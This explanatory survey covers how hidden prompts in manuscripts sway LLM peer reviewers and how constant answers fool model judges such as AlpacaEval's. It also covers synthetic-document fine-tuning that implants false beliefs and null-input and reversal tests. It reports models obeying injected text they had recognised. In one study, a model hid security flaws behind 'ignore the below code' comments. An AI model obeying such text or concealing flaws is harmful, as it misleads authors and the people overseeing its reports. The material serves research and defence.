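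| Model | Changed its verdict | Changed its verdict despite the warning | Reported the hidden text when warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 99.4% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.8% | 85.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 83.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 57.2% | 38.9% | 98.8% |

Even without the warning, Claude noticed the hidden text in 19 manuscripts and refused to review them.

Overall, the warning lowered the share of changed verdicts only from 84.4% to 76.8%, and Tomazini and colleagues conclude that it made no meaningful difference. But the models had accepted 89% of the manuscripts at first, so most of the hidden text asked for rejection, which no author would want. The warning lowered the success rate of these requests only from 86% to 81%. It lowered the success rate of requests for acceptance from 75% (58 of 77) to 40% (31 of 77), and for Claude from 15 of 32 to 3 of 32.

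Some of those changes from rejection to acceptance may have happened by chance. The models agreed with one another hardly more than they would have by chance, so some rejections were probably arbitrary, and a second review of the same clean manuscript might have reversed them. The researchers didn't test this by having the models review clean manuscripts twice. The omission matters much less for the requests for rejection, because models that accept 89% of manuscripts would seldom reverse an acceptance by chance.

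### Models that resisted

Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues found much smaller effects in *Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?* (CEUR Workshop Proceedings, vol. 4130). They hid several sentences urging acceptance on every page of 400 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference. On a scale from 1 to 10, GPT-4o mini's average score rose by about 0.3 points and Gemini 1.5 Flash's by about 0.4. Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores didn't change significantly. In one case, GPT-4o mini detected the hidden text and gave the paper a score of 1.

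An open request from the reviewer changed scores far more than text hidden in the paper did. When the prompt asked for rejection and a low score, GPT-4o mini's average fell by about 1.4 points and Gemini 2.0 Flash's by 1.4 to 1.7. Adding the hidden text to the same papers raised GPT-4o mini's average by about 0.4 points and made no significant difference to either version of Gemini.

Gemini 2.0 Flash is the most puzzling case because it gave every manipulated manuscript full marks in Choi's experiment. Bonifazi prompted the model to act as a rigorous reviewer and apply the conference's acceptance rate, but strictness alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because Choi's strict prompt did not protect Gemini. The hidden text was also worded differently. It may not always have reached the model, since software that converts pages to images would lose white text on a white background.

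Newer models vary just as widely. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, had 12 models review 898 conference papers with and without a hidden instruction. They used a doctored font, so that a person saw an ordinary notice where the model received the instruction. They then looked at papers that a model had scored below 8 out of 10 without the instruction. The ranges below cover the three conferences in the sample:

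| Model | Score rose to 8 or more | Score rose at all | Fewer negative comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26–94% | 26–96% | 21–36% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63–69% | 73–74% | 31–50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0–8% | 9–13% | 38–41% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0–5% | 7–13% | 30–34% |

Without a second review of the clean papers for comparison, the last column doesn't support Li and colleagues' conclusion that the instruction softened criticism even in models whose scores barely moved. The number of negative comments will vary somewhat between two reviews of the same paper. If it is equally likely to rise or fall, it could easily fall in a third of cases with no hidden text. The same variation could explain the few scores that rose for GPT-5.4 and Claude.

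Resistance to one instruction also doesn't guarantee resistance to another. In further tests on Gemini 3 Flash, the instruction's wording had the largest effect, and the strongest wording almost completely determined the outcome. The instruction worked best at the end of the paper (position had also mattered for the false expert note). Repeating it didn't consistently increase its effect. Li and colleagues didn't test different wordings on the models that resisted.

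### Obeying the text or missing the flaws

A model that detects the flaws in a paper may still recommend acceptance because the document instructs it to. A person could then discard the verdict and still use the list of problems. If the model instead fails to detect the flaws, the whole review is unreliable.

Choi and colleagues found signs of both. Their models often followed the hidden text even when they had identified a flaw, but they also reported fewer flaws. They mentioned at least one of the flaws planted in the results section in 62.2% of manuscripts with hidden text, compared with 74.4% of those without it. The share of reviews that found every planted flaw fell from 18.9% to 8.5%. This drop came almost entirely from the methods section, where the rate fell from 56.3% to 25.6%, because the models almost never found all the flaws in the other two sections, with or without hidden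 text.

The preprint's third prompt told the models to reject the paper. The hidden text then had no significant effect on scores, but the models still detected flaws less well. So they did not miss flaws only because they were writing favourable reviews.

These results could still reflect obedience. The researchers looked for the flaws in the same reviews that the hidden text was meant to influence, and a model that follows an instruction to praise a paper may leave out problems it has detected. They don't report asking about the flaws separately. One could do so by giving a model the manipulated manuscript in a new conversation and asking only for a list of errors in the methods. If the list were as complete as the one for the clean manuscript, it would mean that the model had read the paper correctly and left the flaws out of its review to follow the instruction.

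A shorter list would be harder to interpret, because an instruction to overlook weaknesses also applies when the model is asked to list them. Neutral questions would help, like asking a persona for the two rates in the gun table. If the planted flaw is a percentage that doesn't match the document's table, the researcher can ask the model to calculate the percentage from the table and quote the one in the text, without asking whether anything is wrong.

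A model may follow a hidden instruction even after noticing it. When warned to disregard such text, DeepSeek reported it in 61.1% of the 180 manuscripts but changed its verdict on all but one. In most cases, then, it evidently followed text it had recognized as something to disregard.

### Constant answers that beat real ones

Prompt injection also affects model judges. Developers use these judges to rank other models, which gives some people a reason to manipulate them. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, showed how far the judges of the time could be manipulated. They submitted a "null model", a program that returned the same text for every question, to AlpacaEval 2.0. For each of the test's 805 questions, an early version of GPT-4 Turbo chose between the submitted answer and one from a reference model.

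The constant text won 76.9% of the comparisons, or 86.5% after the test adjusted for length. The best verified real model won 57.5% after the same adjustment. The constant text answered none of the questions, so the judge's preference for it was an arbitrary inference.

The successful text imitated the layout of the form in which the judge received the question and the two answers, so the judge apparently mistook part of the answer for the form. This alone gave an adjusted win rate of 76.8%, and an automated search then found a string of characters that made the text more effective. Constant answers that tried to persuade the judge, by claiming to be accurate and complete or by simply telling it to choose them, won less than 1% of the time.

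The imitation almost never fooled two Llama 3 models used as judges, with unadjusted win rates of at most 1.4%. A search directed at those models raised the rates to 86% and 92%. A judge that resists a standard attack may therefore still be vulnerable to someone who can query it thousands of times.

Later studies have found weaknesses in other judges, though none of those named here is among the strongest models of late 2026:

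- *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o accepted answers consisting only of punctuation as correct up to 35% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 and o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, were also susceptible to nearly empty answers. Punctuation contains no instruction to obey, so this is a failure of judgment and not prompt injection. Judges that the researchers retrained against such answers accepted almost none.
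- *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded 72% to 74% of the time on two Gemma 3 models, the larger of which did hardly better than the smaller. For GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the rates were between 25% and 46%.
- According to *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), changing only the prompt template can shift a judge's robustness by up to 40 percentage points. The survey also describes a commercial judge from Alibaba that withstood conventional attacks but raised its average scores from about 1.5 to over 6 when an optimized text came with long irrelevant padding.

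### Checking for hidden influence and removing it

The most direct check is to compare verdicts on the same document with and without the hidden text. The clean version needs at least two reviews, to show how much verdicts vary on their own. The acceptance rate without hidden text also matters. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews*, reports acceptance rates of up to 100% with hidden text, but many models accepted more than 95% of papers without it. For those models, a 100% rate would reflect their leniency more than the effect of the attack.

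A user who doesn't know whether a file contains hidden text can still make a version without it. Converting each page to an image, and extracting the text from the image if necessary, leaves roughly what a person would see. That should remove both white text and the doctored font. If the model's verdicts on the two versions differ by more than its verdicts on the same file vary between runs, something invisible in the original is probably affecting the result. This check can't detect visible influence. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) argues that authors can game AI reviewers by revising only a paper's presentation.

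One way to test a judge is to submit a simple null input, such as a blank answer or one unrelated to the question, and see whether it ever wins. This test is easy to run and needs no human labels, but a judge that rejects obvious nonsense can still be vulnerable to an attack designed to fool it, as the Llama 3 results show.

Separating instructions from content is meant to prevent the problem that these checks detect. The prompt can put markers around the document and tell the model to treat everything between them as material for review. An author who knows the markers can imitate them, which is essentially how the constant answer worked. Keeping the exact form secret didn't help much. Zheng and colleagues optimized their text on reworded versions of the form, and it still won 92.1% of length-adjusted comparisons when Llama 3 8B judged it using the original form. A filter for improbable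 text didn't reliably catch it either.

New random markers for each review would be much harder to imitate. But they only show where the document begins and ends, and DeepSeek's behaviour suggests that a model can identify those boundaries and still obey the document. A stronger safeguard would be to keep the document from the model that gives the verdict. One model could fill in a form about the sample size, the controls and the main estimates, and a second could assess the study from the form alone. A hidden instruction might still corrupt some entries, but a person could check the form against the paper. The second model would also miss any detail that the form doesn't cover.

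Developers can also train models to resist hidden prompts. In *SafeReview*, Xin, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write increasingly effective hidden prompts and another to give consistent reviews with and without them. The second model resisted such attacks better than static defences did, including attacks from other types of model. But consistent reviews can still be wrong, since a reviewer may miss the same flaw both times. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested 15 attacks and 8 defences on model judges and found no defence that offered the best balance of robustness, usefulness and cost.

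### Hidden prompts as traps for reviewers

Conference organizers have used the same technique against reviewers. ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, let some reviewers use approved models, while others agreed not to use any. The organizers then hid an instruction in every submitted paper, telling any model that read it to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000.

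*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) announced that the conference had rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because reviewers associated with them had broken its rules. One version of the post puts the number of these reviewers at 398 and another at 506.

Finding both phrases in a review is strong evidence that a model helped write it. Journal Metrics reports that the instruction worked more than 80% of the time on most of the models tested, and puts the probability of even one false accusation across all the reviews at about 0.0001. For those models, the likelihood ratio is therefore at least 0.8/0.0001, or 8,000. Not finding them is much weaker evidence that no model was used, because the model may not have followed the instruction or the reviewer may have edited the phrases out.

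NeurIPS 2026 bans reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots and has set a similar trap, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). Sören Auer, a computer scientist assigned eight papers, objected that the trap presumes bad faith and so damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Sara Atito, an AI researcher, called it a poor mechanism that doesn't address the larger problems with peer review. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, replied that researchers there had expressed "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviews pasted from a chatbot.

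The trap can also lead reviewers to penalize honest authors. Auer converts papers to Word files, which made the hidden text visible, and he initially rejected the first paper because he thought its authors had planted it. He withdrew the objection after finding the same kind of text in a second paper. The organizers say they tell reviewers who notice the text not to penalize the paper, but they can only do so if the reviewer contacts them. Models can also wrongly penalize a paper for the text, as GPT-4o mini did when it gave one the lowest possible score. At ICML, where some reviewers were allowed to use models, the trap could have lowered honest authors' scores in the same way.

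The NeurIPS trap may also provide weaker evidence than ICML's. The phrases that The Transmitter quotes are ordinary academic English, which a person might well write unprompted. Atito also found the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed, so a reviewer who has seen it once knows which phrases to delete.

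## Fine-tuning a belief into a model

Unlike a prompt hidden in a document, fine-tuning can steer a model in every later conversation. The best-studied way to do this is *synthetic document fine-tuning*, in which researchers train a model on thousands of invented texts that take a false claim for granted. They hope to use it to overwrite dangerous knowledge or expose models with harmful aims. Anthropic also trains Claude partly on synthetic documents, but these reflect the company's written principles for the model and are not meant to teach it falsehoods.

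Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, set out the method, and Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, developed it further. It works as follows:

1. Write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting evidence and consequences.
2. Have a language model list the kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, then plan and write many documents of each kind.
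3. Have the model criticize and revise each document, mainly so that it agrees with the description.
4. Train the target model to predict the text of these documents, as it did with ordinary text in its original training. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each (a token is one of the short pieces into which a model splits text) and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages. They also put a tag at the start of each invented document, because models trained without the tag and the web pages kept bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations.
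5. Test what the model says about the claim, what it infers from it, and whether it still holds the claim when challenged.

Writing the documents for one claim cost about $80.

Wang and colleagues worked mainly with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Slocum and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B and trained it on one false claim at a time, 24 in all. They sorted the claims by how plausible a model should find them:

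| Kind of false claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

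These models are old by the standards of late 2026. Within the range of sizes the two studies covered, larger models adopted the false claims at least as readily as smaller ones.

### What a trained model says and does

Wang and colleagues say that a model believes a claim if its behavior is consistent with the claim in many contexts, but their tests mostly measure stated belief. Two tests are multiple choice, and a third uses open questions about the topic. In the strictest test, the model sees the true and false accounts together and has to say which is more likely. The trained models' answers usually agreed with the false claim, but less often on the strictest test, where their scores fell steadily as the claims became less plausible.

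Slocum and colleagues also tested whether models use a claim when nobody asks about it. They trained a model to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, then asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Trained models generally relied on the false claims in such tasks, except for some of the least plausible claims. Models given the claim only in a prompt did too. Editing the few weights that seem to store a particular fact worked poorly.

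Another implanted claim was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. Without mentioning Fibonacci, the researchers asked the trained model whether a finance degree should require psychology courses. The model recommended the courses and cited studies that exist only in the invented documents. When they asked it to estimate the tuition revenue of such programmes, it listed the same studies among the reasons for demand.

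These answers contain false information, but their reasoning isn't obviously biased. The model is reasoning from a false premise rather than towards a favoured conclusion. If the studies were real, they would be a sensible reason to teach psychology to future traders, so a reader who checked only the logic would find little wrong.

Claims spread further when the training documents were varied. Models trained on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions about as well as models trained on varied documents, but applied the claim much less in indirect tasks. Claims can also spread too far. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* used probes to track changes in related beliefs in two small Llama models. For example, training on the discovery of a new planet might make a model expect new astronomy textbooks. The 3B model's related beliefs changed in the expected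 direction, but so did control beliefs that should have stayed the same. The 8B model's control beliefs mostly stayed stable, but its related beliefs did not always update.

### Challenges and contrary evidence

Slocum and colleagues challenged the implanted beliefs in several ways. Telling the model that its recent training had contained something false, and that it should answer from common sense and first principles, lowered belief only slightly. When asked to find the errors in a text that presented the claim as true, the model typically missed them unless the claim was among the least plausible. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against the claim for four turns. The trained models mostly kept their beliefs and often argued that Claude was mistaken, citing details from the invented world.

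Models that were given the claim only in a prompt often gave it up in these debates, even though the researchers had picked the most effective of 20 prompts written to be as convincing as possible. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) combined the two methods by using synthetic documents to train a model to believe whatever facts its prompt supplies. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but the trained model still gave up its beliefs under repeated push-back more than models trained on a single claim did.

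More reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and had it think for up to about 1,200 tokens while looking for contradictions with its other knowledge. It switched between the false account and the true one in at most 10% of its reasoning traces. In one trace, it wrote that 350°F is commonly advised for cakes but still settled on 450°F.

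Wang and colleagues came closer to testing the models against contrary evidence by putting the full true account in the system prompt. The models then mostly chose the true option on multiple-choice questions, but they still often favoured the false account when they answered in their own words or compared the two accounts.

Trained models sometimes give up the belief, mainly when the claim is implausible. When they keep it, it is unclear from the results whether they ignored the contrary evidence, reinterpreted it or weighed it fairly against a strong belief. The debates look most like reinterpretation, because the models answered objections with invented support. But a person who had read thousands of consistent reports of a fact would also answer objections by citing them.

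A model can keep a belief after reading evidence against it without being biased. Suppose training has left a model 99% sure that cakes bake best at 450°F, and it then reads a baking trial whose result is 20 times more likely if that belief is false. By Bayes' rule, its odds should fall from 99 to 1 to about 5 to 1, a probability of 0.83, so it should still recommend 450°F. A second independent result of the same strength should lower the probability to 0.20 and change the recommendation.

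The model judge in these studies recorded only which account an answer fitted better, so it would have scored the first of these updates as no change. It also set aside ambiguous answers, which may be where a model was starting to doubt the claim. One could test how a trained model reads evidence by showing it two versions of the baking trial, one favouring 350°F and one favouring 450°F, and asking how strong the evidence is in each. A model that rates both equally strong and keeps its belief has a firm prior, while one that finds flaws only in the trial favouring 350°F shows motivated inference.

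Longer use might also weaken an implanted belief. Wang and colleagues did not thoroughly test what happens when a model is repeatedly exposed to contrary information, and they suggest that an agent with regular access to outside sources might gradually correct itself.

### Why implausible claims take hold less well

After training on the false inverse cube law, Claude 3.5 Haiku used it to solve a physics problem, but it chose the correct law when it was shown descriptions of both and asked which was true. Wang and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a model they had trained to believe that human reviewers always skip code below a comment such as "ignore the below code". When a system prompt told the model to hide security flaws in code, it sometimes added such comments, even though it almost never endorsed the claim when comparing it with the true account. A model can therefore act on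 a claim that it rejects when asked directly, so a test of stated belief can miss the effect of training.

The best predictor of whether the model would adopt a claim was the probability it gave to the false answers before training. In Slocum's data, this probability explained about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. The model's own rating of how plausible each claim sounded predicted much less. Implausible claims also needed more documents, and more varied ones. With the same amount of training, repeating 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones lowered agreement with the claim about code comments from 80% to 50% on open questions. Repetition had little effect on more plausible claims.

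One reason is presumably that a claim about a golfer conflicts with little else the model has learned, while a new law of gravity conflicts with most of physics. The invented world needs an explanation for why the length of the year hasn't changed, for example, and anything left unexplained is evidence against the claim.

Some of the model's agreement with plausible claims after fine-tuning reflects what it would have guessed anyway. For the period after its original training data ended, the researchers chose surprising true events and invented versions in which those events didn't happen. The model often found the false version more likely even before fine-tuning.

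The dependence on prior probability fits Bayes' rule, which requires more evidence for a less likely claim. But the models did not weigh how reliable the evidence was. In some runs, Slocum and colleagues opened every document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version also listed the false parts. Neither notice had much effect except on claims that contradict basic knowledge, although the models easily recognized the documents as false when asked whether to trust them. It also made no difference whether the documents attributed the claims to famous institutions, invented ones or none.

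If somebody would write a document whether or not its claim is true, the document has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence for the claim. The notice describes these documents that way, but the models still learned the claims from them. By contrast, Shapira and colleagues found that when claims appear in a prompt, models follow a source more often if its stated record is better. Apparently a model can judge the reliability of a text it is asked about without using that judgment when it learns from the text.

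Slocum and colleagues found one training format that kept the model from adopting the false belief. They trained it on chats with a system prompt that described the account as false and instructed the model to pretend it was true. Without that prompt, the trained model no longer endorsed the claim. They think the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. That would also fit the finding that models can speak as Darwin without representing his errors as true.

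### What probes add

Probes offer a measure of belief that doesn't depend on the model's answers. In both studies, probes trained on simple true and false statements mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. But Slocum and colleagues got nearly the same result for claims supplied only in a prompt, even though models often abandoned those claims when challenged. So these probes can't distinguish a firm belief from a shallow one.

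In a stricter test, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on 20 false and 20 true claims at once. They then used a probe to look for any single direction in the model's activations that separated false claims from true ones, including claims left out of the probe's training. The probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all the false events dated after the end of the model's training data and three of the five dated before it. The model apparently represented these events much like genuine knowledge.

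Even a successful probe doesn't prove disbelief, because it may have picked up traces of the wording in the invented documents, which expressed surprise more often than ordinary web text does. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, which partly replicates Wang's study, regards measurement as the main problem for this line of work. It describes models as having a collection of belief-like tendencies instead of clear-cut beliefs, which would explain why a model can calculate with a law of gravity that it also calls false.

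### Training preferences and training better updating

Besides supplying premises through synthetic documents, training can make a model prefer certain conclusions. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training models on liberal or conservative conversations shifted their answers most on direct political questions and less on more distant topics, though it also affected results on a separate test of gender bias. Howe and Carroll used reinforcement learning to give a small model a preference, such as for risky options, and the model increasingly argued that written rules against its preferred choices permitted them.

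Training can also improve how models update on evidence. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), Linlu Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned language models to match the predictions of a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly. The program updated its estimate of a simulated user's preferences after each flight the user chose, then predicted the next choice. The fine-tuned models became better at using each new choice, and the improvement carried over to tasks they weren't trained on, such as recommending hotels.

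The program's early predictions are often wrong, because it has seen only a few choices. They are still good training examples, because they match the evidence available at that point. Shapira and colleagues apply the same standard to sycophancy, judging an update by the support available when the model makes it, not by whether the new answer turns out to be correct. A model trained only on correct answers could learn to sound certain before the evidence justified it.

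It is less clear that such training would help against steering. The flight task gives the model no reason to prefer one conclusion, so success there doesn't show that a model would update against an implanted claim or an assigned political view. Such training can also have side effects. For example, one of Atwell and colleagues' methods increased deference to strangers. Shapira and colleagues found that efforts to reduce deference to users can make models less willing to follow reliable sources, so a fair test should include both good evidence the model should accept and bad evidence it should resist.

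## Tests with empty, repeated and reversed inputs, and with belief updates

Most people who use a commercial model see only its answers, so they can't train a probe or replay an agent thousands of times. They can still check whether the answers depend on the evidence by changing the input in ways that should have a predictable effect on the answer. If they remove a difference from the data, the model should stop reporting it, and if they reverse a question, the answer should reverse too.

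### Identical answers with different labels

In *Real signals or artificial stereotypes?*, Adam Kucharski describes testing Microsoft Copilot in 2026 with two identical sets of data. He generated 2,000 short survey responses about emotions, labelled them "UK", labelled an exact copy "US", and shuffled the two sets together. When he asked how the countries differed, Copilot's output described differences mainly in tone, intensity and wording style.

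He then made five copies of 200 statements about career hopes, one for each of five countries. Copilot's keyword counts were the same for every country because the statements were identical. Copilot then offered a more detailed analysis, in which Italians were three times as likely as Britons to want a career in the arts, and Americans were 1.5 times as focused on business as the French.

Kucharski attributes the result to Copilot filling in national stereotypes. Frailey (2026) tested this in *Don't Trust LLMs with Open-Ended Text Analysis* by replacing the country names with numbers. Copilot still described differences, even in its "think deeper" mode, and in the career analysis it gave each numbered country the flag of a real one. So stereotypes may have supplied some of the details, but Copilot didn't need country names to report differences. The request may have been enough, since Kucharski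 asked how the countries differed, which presupposes that they did, and Frailey asked Copilot to look for differences.

Claude Opus 4.6 did better on the same files. It wrote code to count the statements, found that they were identical and suggested that somebody might be testing it. But counting can only detect exact copies, so Frailey also gave Claude 1,000 different responses with country numbers assigned at random. Claude reported "real but moderate" differences between the five countries.

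Those differences were in the file, but only by chance. With about 200 responses per country and a feature that appears in 20% of responses, the highest and lowest of five countries will differ by 6 or 7 percentage points on average. Claude compared opening verbs, certainty, framing and themes, which gave it several chances to find a gap of that size. Random labels are a better null input than duplicates because the file looks like ordinary data. Miao and colleagues' shuffled immigration figures work the same way.

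These are single demonstrations, so they don't show how often either model makes such errors. A likelihood ratio also requires two rates: how often a model reports a finding when there is one, and how often it reports one when there is none. Null inputs measure only the second. A model that never reported a difference would pass every null test, so testers also need to plant a real difference in a second copy of the data and check that the model finds it.

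### Images that nobody supplied

For a model that reads images, the simplest null input is a question about an image with no image attached. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, wrote 200 such questions in 20 categories, such as what type of fracture is visible in a chest X-ray. The models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average, which the researchers call a *mirage*. When they added instructions commonly used in evaluations, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time.

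The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, without supplying the image. It often said that the image was normal or that it could not give a diagnosis, but it more often named a disease, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If a photograph failed to upload, the model could therefore give an alarming diagnosis, with nothing in the text to show that it had seen no photograph.

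The models also did well on standard tests without the images, keeping 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy across four models and six tests. Part of this is guessing. On MicroVQA, a microscopy test with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and 43.8% without them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. Guessing alone would give 20%. If we subtract that from both scores, GPT-5.1 still kept 57% of its apparent skill at reading microscope images.

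Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a test by removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. On MicroVQA this left 23% of the questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy on them, with images, was 15.4%. But the filter would remove about half the questions even from a test where every question required the image, because at least one of three models guessing independently would be right on 49% of five-option questions. The 15.4% score is also below chance, probably because the filter tends to keep questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. The researchers say the cleaned scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

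When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three tests they used. They suggest that a model answering as if it had an image uses patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when told to guess. Whatever the reason, a null test should not tell the model that the input is missing, because the warning changes the behaviour the test is meant to measure.

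*Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that a single answer about a real image can't show whether the model used the image. To find out, one has to compare it with the answer the model gives when the image is missing. Even then, matching answers might mean only that the question was easy to answer from its wording.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) used a more demanding comparison in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*. They asked each of 1,000 questions four times, with the correct image, a black image, an image from an unrelated field, and a wrong image from the same field, such as another patient's X-ray. Ten models without special training gave mirages for 45% to 88% of the invalid images.

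The researchers trace the problem to the training objective, which rewards a model for giving a high probability to the correct answer A, given a question Q and an image V. The best possible model that ignores the image does worse on this objective than the best possible model that uses it, but only by the following amount:

loss without the image − loss with the image = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

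H is entropy, the uncertainty about the answer, and I is the information the image adds once the question is known. If the wording of a question nearly determines its answer, I is close to zero and training hardly penalizes a model for ignoring the image. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so the model isn't taught to decline to answer in those cases.

Ahmed and colleagues therefore added such images to the training, with a refusal as the correct answer. These are the average results of four training runs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

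| Image shown | Outcome counted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, unrelated field | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, same field | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct | Refusal to answer | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The main drawback, shown in the last row, is that the model also refused to answer for some correct images, at a rate that varied from 3.5% to 25% between training runs. Prompting did worse on this measure. An instruction to abstain when the image didn't support the question lowered mirages to 7% on a separate set of questions, but the model then refused to answer for about 38% of the correct images.

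A further experiment shows that a simple null test can mislead. After training only on correct and black images, the model stopped describing black images but gave mirages for 92% of the wrong images, far more than before training. It had learned to recognize a black image rather than to check whether an image showed what the question was about.

The absolute rates in this study are probably too high. People who labelled 420 of the answers disagreed with about 40% of the model judge's mirage verdicts, after weighting for the sampling method, while the judge seldom missed a real mirage. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of 57% to 75% for 14 models, and 7.5% when a separate program checked how well each image matched its question and withheld the doubtful answers.

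Null tests also need repeating. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026) pairs 30 solvable problems with flawed twins that have no valid solution. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the flawed twins in three runs, but only 12 in a later run, when its predecessor, Opus 4.8, rejected 9. Any one of the first three runs alone would have made Opus 5 look far more reliable than Opus 4.8.

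### Reversed questions

A model that answers yes to "Is X larger than Y?" should answer no to "Is Y larger than X?". Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on 4,834 such pairs in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, with no hint or stated belief in the prompt. The questions compared facts such as film release dates, book lengths and the locations of places.

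In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared a river in India with a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it reasoned correctly from their hemispheres and answered no. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents and again answered no. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no to the first 198 times and to the second 126 times.

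The two counts show how strongly each of the model's answers counts as evidence on this pair. The model answers no 99% of the time when no is correct and 63% of the time when it is wrong, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. If all its other answers were yes, a yes has a likelihood ratio of 37, so the rarer answer is the stronger evidence, as it was with the steered reader.

Arcuschin and colleagues asked each question ten times and counted a pair only if it met three conditions:

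- The model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across similar questions, its answers leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points.
- The version it got wrong more often was the one whose correct answer went against that leaning.

The resulting rates, which therefore leave out occasional contradictions, were 13.5% for GPT-4o mini, 7.4% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 6.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rate when it reasoned before answering, at 0.04%, or two pairs. None of these models is among the leading ones of late 2026. Newer models did not always have lower rates. Without the extra reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a rate of 1.84%, compared with 0.45% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

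The lowest rates are hard to interpret because the researchers estimate that about 2% of the pairs are still ambiguous in a way that could justify giving the same answer to both. An earlier version of the study, which filtered out ambiguous pairs less strictly, found rates of 3.2% to 19.6%.

Allowing more reasoning slightly raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate. With a small reasoning budget, the model declined at least once to answer for lack of information on 27% of the questions. With the largest budget, it did so on 6.5%, and on some of the others it made up reasons for a yes or a no.

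It is also possible that the models weren't rationalizing. The wording of a question might affect which facts a model recalls, and different facts could honestly lead to different answers. In 52% of the counted pairs, the typical model changed the facts but not the argument, for example by giving two release dates for one film. Faulty recall might explain these cases. In another 18%, the model used the same facts and changed only the argument. Those cases look more like motivated inference, although the favoured conclusion here is just "yes" or "no".

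A reversal test works only if the two answers exclude each other. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 models, the share of yes answers to questions about a choice fell from 48% to 31% when the question named both options. The models more often said no to both, which is a reasonable way to avoid ranking two matters of taste. A model with a fixed false belief can also pass the test. For example, a model that has learned from invented documents that cakes bake best at 450°F can give consistent but wrong answers to both versions of a question about oven temperatures.

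The order of questions within a conversation can also distort a result. *DERELAB* (2026) asked models whether a conclusion still held after a new piece of information, then whether that information strengthened or weakened it. The models handled information that agreed with the existing belief better than information that went against it. When six of the models answered the questions in the opposite order, this gap stayed the same or grew. But they got worse at judging whether the information strengthened or weakened the conclusion, so some of their earlier success had come from making the second answer fit the first.

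### Beliefs that move predictably

Tests with null inputs and reversals require a researcher to know how the answer should change, which is often impossible for open questions such as whether a paper deserves acceptance. The Martingale Score, which He and colleagues proposed in December 2025, doesn't require known correct answers. It checks whether a model's starting belief alone predicts which way that belief will move, which shouldn't happen if the model weighs evidence soundly.

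To calculate the score, one records a model's belief on many questions as a probability, once before and once after a step of reasoning. One then fits a straight line to the changes:

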